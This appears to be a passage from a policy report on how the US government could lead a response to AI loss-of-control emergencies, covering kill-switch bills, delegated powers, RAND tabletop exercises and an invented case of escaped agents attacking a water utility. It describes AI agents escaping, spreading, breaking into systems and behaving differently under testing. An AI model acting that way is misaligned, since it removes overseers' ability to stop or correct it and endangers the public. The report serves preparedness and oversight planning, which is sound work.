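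The closest proposal in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or stop them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). If the bill passed while Jay Clayton was leading a response, he would have to ask Homeland Security to issue the order. The bill would therefore implicitly strengthen Homeland Security's claim to lead.

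The bill has large gaps. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers systems offered to other people, excludes incidents during structured testing and gives companies 15 days to report. The bill probably would not have applied to OpenAI's agents in July and would not apply to the unreleased model in the invented case. The penalty for defying an emergency order, up to $20 million a day, would give developers a strong incentive to comply, but they can't switch off a copy of a model running on somebody else's account.

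*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, would rather have mandatory monitoring than a shutdown power, because he thinks AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports his view, since the company's staff ended it themselves. But the agents had already broken into another company's systems, so monitoring and a way to stop them would both have been useful.

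Colgan and colleagues object on more practical grounds that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. An official with all the necessary legal powers would still need to know which servers to name in the order.

### Borrowing powers from other agencies

The other view is that the lead should prepare to use powers other officials hold. FEMA already agrees on the wording of common mission assignments with other agencies before a disaster, so staff only have to fill in the details. For AI, the lead could keep drafts of a warrant application, an export-control letter, a CISA directive and a request to a foreign government. Each department's lawyers could then settle disagreements over the wording before an emergency.

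The lead could also agree with the cloud companies on what kind of order they would accept and how they would check that it was genuine. Federal law already lets a provider volunteer a customer's data if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they make joint emergency plans, and FEMA used it during Covid-19 to let companies cooperate on medical supplies. Cloud companies could use a similar plan to close accounts at the same time, though an agreement among American companies would not bind the foreign company in the invented case.

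A President can go further and delegate his own powers in advance. President Biden did this in his 2023 executive order on AI, which called for record-keeping on foreigners who rent American cloud computing, including to train large models that might help hackers. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), authorised the Commerce Secretary to use "all powers granted to the President by IEEPA" for that purpose. It relied on a cyber emergency that Obama had declared in 2015, so Biden did not need to declare a new one. A similar order could let the lead agency freeze a foreign customer's accounts during an AI emergency without going back to the President. Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, and any later President could revoke a new one too.

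Delegation has legal limits too. The general delegation statute lets the President give his powers to heads of departments and agencies and to other officials confirmed by the Senate. That covers Clayton and the Homeland Security Secretary but not a National Security Advisor with no other post, so Marco Rubio could receive these powers only as Secretary of State. The President also cannot delegate powers he doesn't have, such as a judge's power to issue a warrant.

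Opponents of this approach say that an official who holds a power may refuse to use it. An Attorney General might not want to ask a judge for a warrant on weak evidence, and the lead would have to take the disagreement to the President. In June the officials who wanted the order and the secretary who could sign it agreed, so the episode doesn't show what happens when they disagree. A refusal may also be justified, and giving one agency every power would remove that check.

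The executive branch might also use vague powers to threaten companies. Emil Michael, a vice chair of Clayton's White House task force, has said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not cooperate, according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. Critics object that no statute or published rules would tell a company when it was not cooperating. Drafted orders would be easier to defend if the government published the conditions for using them.

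Borrowing other agencies' powers seems good enough where those powers already exist, provided the President backs the lead agency and the drafts are ready. But borrowing cannot fill the largest gap, the lack of a power to order a privately run model in the United States to be stopped when nobody has committed a crime and no foreigner is involved. Only Congress can clearly create that power, and it could give the power to an agency other than the lead.

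### What a ruling or a statute would settle

A court ruling on an order like Lutnick's could settle whether remote use of a model is an export. If the government won, Commerce could quickly cut off foreign users of any comparable model. If it lost, the controls would mainly cover transfers of weights and other technology. Neither ruling would decide who may order a shutdown in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would settle much the same question faster if the Senate passed it and Trump signed it.

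A shutdown law would have to specify who could use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers have left these questions unclear. A useful law would also cover models that companies run only internally, apply to cloud providers as well as developers, and protect a provider that obeys an order in good faith from being sued by its customers.

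In a November report, California officials recommended that the state be able to halt an AI model immediately if there is compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger passed. The state does not have this power now. If California's legislature created it before Congress created a federal equivalent, the federal lead agency might have to ask the governor's staff to stop a model run by a California company.

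The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* argues that legislators should define the trigger, scope and duration of such powers before an emergency. It also argues that a company's internal warning should not count as a trigger without independent scrutiny. These limits make sense for an order that takes a public product away from millions of people. In the invented case, the developer's warning would be almost the only evidence on Saturday morning, so a law might permit a very short order based on that warning and require independent confirmation to extend it.

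Lieu told reporters in November that Congress could pass his bill before its session ends in January. He will then join the Democratic leadership in the House, where his party will have at least 259 seats. It will have 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Before the midterm elections, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a shutdown law would need Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Among Republicans, Moran supports the idea and Senator John Kennedy might. In September, however, the Senate blocked Kennedy's own bill, which would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down.

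## Should the lead be named in advance or on the day?

The President could sign an order this week naming a lead agency for AI emergencies, while Congress may take years to pass a shutdown law. He could also wait and choose a lead once an emergency happens, as Trump did when he handed the Covid-19 response to FEMA. Waiting is the default, because Obama's 2016 directive on incidents without a disaster declaration leaves the choice until an incident occurs.

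### The case for naming one now

An agency that knows it will lead can practise, which would matter more for AI than for most hazards. State emergency managers and FEMA's regional staff have responded to hurricanes together for decades, but a cloud company's security chief, a CAISI tester and the superintendent of a water utility have probably never spoken. A lead named in advance could collect their phone numbers and check that someone answers at weekends. It could also get CISA and the FBI, with their lawyers present, to settle before an emergency which of them decides when to cut off a model.

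Wasil and colleagues point out that planners in counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness work without knowing the nature or timing of the next event, which counters sceptics' objection that nobody can plan for an event whose form is unknown. A pandemic planner can predict that hospitals will run short of masks without knowing which virus is coming. Fewer needs are predictable for AI, but responding to almost any loss of control would require the developer's logs and somebody in government who can interpret them. CNAS also recommends preparing contingency plans for AI risk scenarios so that officials can act faster.

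Naming a lead in advance would achieve little by itself. Two federal plans had named HHS as the lead before the Crimson Contagion exercise, and officials still disagreed about what HHS was in charge of. This supports naming a lead and then rehearsing with it. An order naming the lead would take almost no resources, but rehearsals take staff time, which CISA and CAISI are short of.

### The case for waiting

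AI emergencies may have little in common except that they involve AI. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, has run some crisis exercises in which rogue AI agents attack infrastructure and others about an AI-enabled biological crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports that players in the biological exercises thought the government needed capabilities including biological surveillance, early-warning systems and counterintelligence. An agency chosen for its skill at finding intruders on computer networks would have little to offer hospitals in a biological crisis.

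A lead named early may also suit the previous crisis rather than the next one. Trump signed his June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, two months after Mythos had alarmed the banks, and Lawfare's summary of its aims begins with hardening information systems against outside threats. If he had named an emergency lead that day, he would probably have picked Treasury, the NSA or CISA, which got the main tasks, and not Clayton, whose task force came four months later.

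Most proposals are still designed with cyberattacks in mind. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) describes an August report that proposes making AI companies a critical-infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency protecting models and data centres. That would be a sensible way to defend developers from hackers, but in the invented case CISA would be protecting the developer while also stopping its agents.

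The chosen agency might also lose its staff or the President's trust. CISA had already lost staff when the President's budget for the next year proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes a source saying that Trump associates the agency with Chris Krebs, the former director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. CISA has since begun hiring again, but a President who distrusts an agency is unlikely to let it lead, even if an earlier order named it.

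Choosing the lead on the day works only if the President can tell what kind of emergency he faces. RAND's exercises suggest that he might not know for a week.

### RAND's exercises

By October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of playing time, according to Girven, who works on the series. A session lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Typically, ten to sixteen people play the NSC's Principals Committee, a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the group recommends a response to the President. The crisis then develops, usually getting worse, and the group makes another recommendation.

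*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions held over two months from spring 2025. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

In the first half, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

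The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they would treat it as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Responding to terrorists might require a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, the United States would have to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The players thought these responses were incompatible, so a wrong guess in the first week could be harmful.

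The choice of lead would probably depend on a guess about who or what caused the emergency. The defence department or an intelligence official would be an obvious choice if China were responsible, the FBI if terrorists were, and perhaps CISA or CAISI if the cause were a runaway model. Waiting to learn the cause would leave the response without a lead for the first week, while guessing might force the President to change leads partway through.

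Players in all four sessions wanted to shut down infected machines, but doubted that the government could do it and did not know which companies it would have to ask. They wanted a plan prepared in advance for finding, tracking and switching off compromised systems. One group pointed out that a widespread AI agent might have compromised the telephone network too. A list of known phone numbers would then need a backup, such as radios or an agreed meeting place.

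RAND's list of what the players wanted has seven capabilities and five playbooks, but no lead agency. This is only weak evidence against naming one, because each session began with the National Security Advisor already chairing a meeting of the cabinet, so the players did not have to decide who would lead. RAND also invited current officials from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, but its list of invited agencies does not include Homeland Security, so a real dispute between CISA and the FBI was unlikely to arise.

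RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* recommends designating "clear leads" for campaigns that cross jurisdictions, partly because state and local officials may have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies. It draws on seven sessions held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players faced a Chinese campaign that exploited American anger about AI and then turned to physical attacks on AI facilities. The recommendation supports naming a lead in advance, though for foreign influence campaigns and not for runaway models.

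Even a lead named years in advance would have nothing to do until somebody decided that an emergency had begun. In three RAND exercises in Europe, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members whose government had backed a fictional model, FlowGPT, that criminals were using for cyberattacks. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the government could no longer rely on its influence over FlowGPT's developer. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* lists the question of when such attacks become a national crisis among the six issues that dominated discussion.

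### Exercises by governments and companies

In June 2024, CISA ran the federal government's first AI incident exercise with private companies. According to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies spent four hours practising how to share information and work together during a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, this exercise and a second one were meant to identify what AI incidents need beyond ordinary cyber procedures. CISA planned to include the lessons in its AI incident playbook.

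The CISA exercises are the best American precedent for what a named lead should do, because the agency that would handle such an incident ran them and companies took part. But they predate Mythos and any publicly known escape, and CISA's role is clearest in a cyber incident.

In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise with the think tank CIGI. Participants explored possible futures for AI, so the exercise was closer to long-range planning than to a drill. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes its findings as preliminary and urges governments to assess the most challenging scenarios immediately.

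AI companies hold private exercises as well. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, relaying an Axios report from October 2026, describes companies working through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages banks, telecommunications or utilities, including how to educate Congress afterwards. OpenAI confirmed that it holds such exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. A company and the government could learn more from a joint exercise, because neither can rehearse the call between them alone.

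### What exercises can show

Tabletop exercises are good at finding what is missing. If four groups of experienced people all ask for a list of systems to shut down and nobody can produce one, the government probably doesn't have a usable list. RAND presents its games as a way to explore a problem before anyone knows which factors matter.

Exercises are much worse at showing which arrangement works best. RAND did not compare groups with and without a named lead. It also adjusted the scenario slightly between sessions, and its analysts chose the key issues from notes of the discussion. The players were told the cause of the attack halfway through, whereas real officials might still be arguing about it months later. They also knew the session would end after two hours, so the exercise can't show whether a cabinet member would give up control of an investigation. The timed trials described earlier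 would be better evidence.

### RAND's study of loss of control

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and five colleagues at RAND define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They then examine existing safeguards for gaps in detection, escalation and containment.

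They found no agreement on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. Governments depend mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently during testing. People can also modify open-source models with almost no oversight.

Somani and colleagues found that developers' published safety frameworks do not agree on how to pass a warning upwards, and that there is no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. An order that named a lead agency but set no threshold would leave that agency waiting for somebody to declare an emergency.

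They concluded that firewalls and malware detection are essential for containment but may be insufficient. Containment may fail altogether if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

They recommend that developers write escalation procedures, train staff to use them and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. Governments should agree with developers on a definition and detection criteria, track computing resources, consider mandatory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers. Developers, AI safety institutes and government departments should coordinate across sectors and borders. The main recommendations do not name a lead department, which is understandable in advice for governments in general.

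The United States has since done part of this. NIST, the NSA and CISA defined a control incident in October 2026, and CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Emil Michael described progress on national reporting standards on 12 November. But the October definition does not specify when a report becomes an emergency.

### A default lead for the first hours

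As a middle option, the President could name a default lead to take charge of any AI emergency at once and hand over under rules written beforehand. Britain's temporary lead works in much the same way. A poor choice of default lead would matter less than a poor choice of permanent lead, because it could be corrected within a day.

The default lead would take the first report, bring the agencies onto a call and start one shared record of events. It would also begin the steps worth taking whatever the cause. RAND's players called these "no-regret", and their examples included defending critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. In the invented case, the water utility could protect itself by running its pumps by hand without alerting anyone, but isolating a data centre might prompt the agents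 to move. The default lead should therefore be free to protect victims, but should consult the technical agencies before taking any action on the model.

CISA could be the default lead. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* describes CISA as the national coordinator in a major cyberattack, so it would already have some experience of the job. A named White House official would suit a wider range of emergencies and could take disputes to the President sooner. Either would need a duty officer on call at night.

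The handover rule is harder to write. The handover could depend on the type of emergency, sorted as in the annex sketch, or on its severity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts loss-of-control incidents into three severity classes and matches responses to them. The President could leave the lowest class with the default lead and lead the response to the highest himself. Officials would have to judge severity by what the model could do next.

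The third trigger would be the passage of 24 hours, after which the President would have to confirm the default lead or name another. Without a deadline, the default lead might stay in charge because nobody wanted to reopen the question.

A handover can itself cause delays, as it did when FEMA took over HHS's task forces in March 2020. The rule could reduce them by putting a deputy from each likely successor on the first call. The first lead would stay in charge until the new one had accepted in writing. The telephone number would stay the same, so the utility and the cloud companies would not need to know about the change.

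### The invented case under four arrangements

The reasoning below is about an invented case and is not evidence. It also favours the three proposals, because it assumes that agencies have agreed to them and follow them, but includes the known flaws of the present arrangement.

The facts are those of the Saturday described at the beginning, when nobody yet knows how the agents got out.

Under the present arrangement, the developer's security staff would call their contact at CAISI, who may not be at work. They might then try the FBI, because they suspect theft. The developer's chief executive may be quicker, since several cabinet members know the heads of the AI companies. In June, a conversation with Amazon's chief executive led to an export order within about a day. Once the White House hears, Trump could put Clayton in charge within minutes, but officials might still disagree about how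 serious the danger was. Sanger and Volz write in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that Washington could barely agree in September on whether there was much to worry about.

With the White House in the lead, the President has already named a coordinator and a deputy, and the developer has the number for their duty officer. The agencies are on a call by noon, and the dispute between the FBI and CISA can reach the President that afternoon. The coordinator still needs CISA and the EPA to help the water utility.

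The developer's loss of control would be enough to activate the AI annex sketched earlier. CISA's desk would take the call, and a team would contact the utility while CAISI studied the logs. Homeland Security would keep the lead whether the agents had escaped or an outsider had released them. But the annex would give Homeland Security no authority over the FBI, so a disagreement about when to close the accounts would still go to the White House.

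Under a **split by task**, the FBI, CISA and CAISI start work in parallel, and each knows its job. This is probably the quickest arrangement until the agencies have to make a joint decision. If they disagree about closing the accounts, and the President hasn't given one of them the deciding vote, they have to take the dispute to the White House, which would have heard it earlier if it had been leading the response.

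| | Present arrangement | White House lead | AI annex | Split by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the first call | A CAISI official, the FBI or a cabinet member | The coordinator's duty officer | CISA's desk | CISA or the FBI |
| Who judges the danger | Nobody in particular | The coordinator, advised by CAISI and others | CAISI | CAISI, with Energy's laboratories and the NSA |
| Who can order a halt | The department or CISA on the federal network; the FBI, with a warrant, on American accounts; the host country or Cyber Command abroad | The same, with the President pressing them to act | The same | The same, with CISA choosing the moment |
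| Who speaks to the public | Unclear; perhaps Trump, Clayton or the company | The White House | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Each agency about its own task |
| Where it stalls | Before the first joint call | When it needs people on site, or the President is busy | When the FBI objects | When the task leads disagree |

The arrangements barely differ on ordering a halt, because none of them adds a legal power. A default lead would remove much of the present arrangement's delay before the first joint call, but would do less to resolve the disagreement between CISA and the FBI.

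The governor could be left out under any of the four. In a May letter to Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, Senate Democrats (2026) complained that the government had no effective plan for coordinating with states and localities on AI-enabled hacking. The annex would probably do best at including the governor because it would draw on FEMA's regional staff.

The utility's lawyers might slow all four. CNA reported in November that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about digital threats, was due to expire in December.

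Different facts would change the comparison. If a published model had helped someone make a pathogen, the first call would probably come from a hospital, and CISA's desk would have to pass it on. If the developer's leaders kept the escape to themselves until Monday, none of the four arrangements would start before then. According to CNA, AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.
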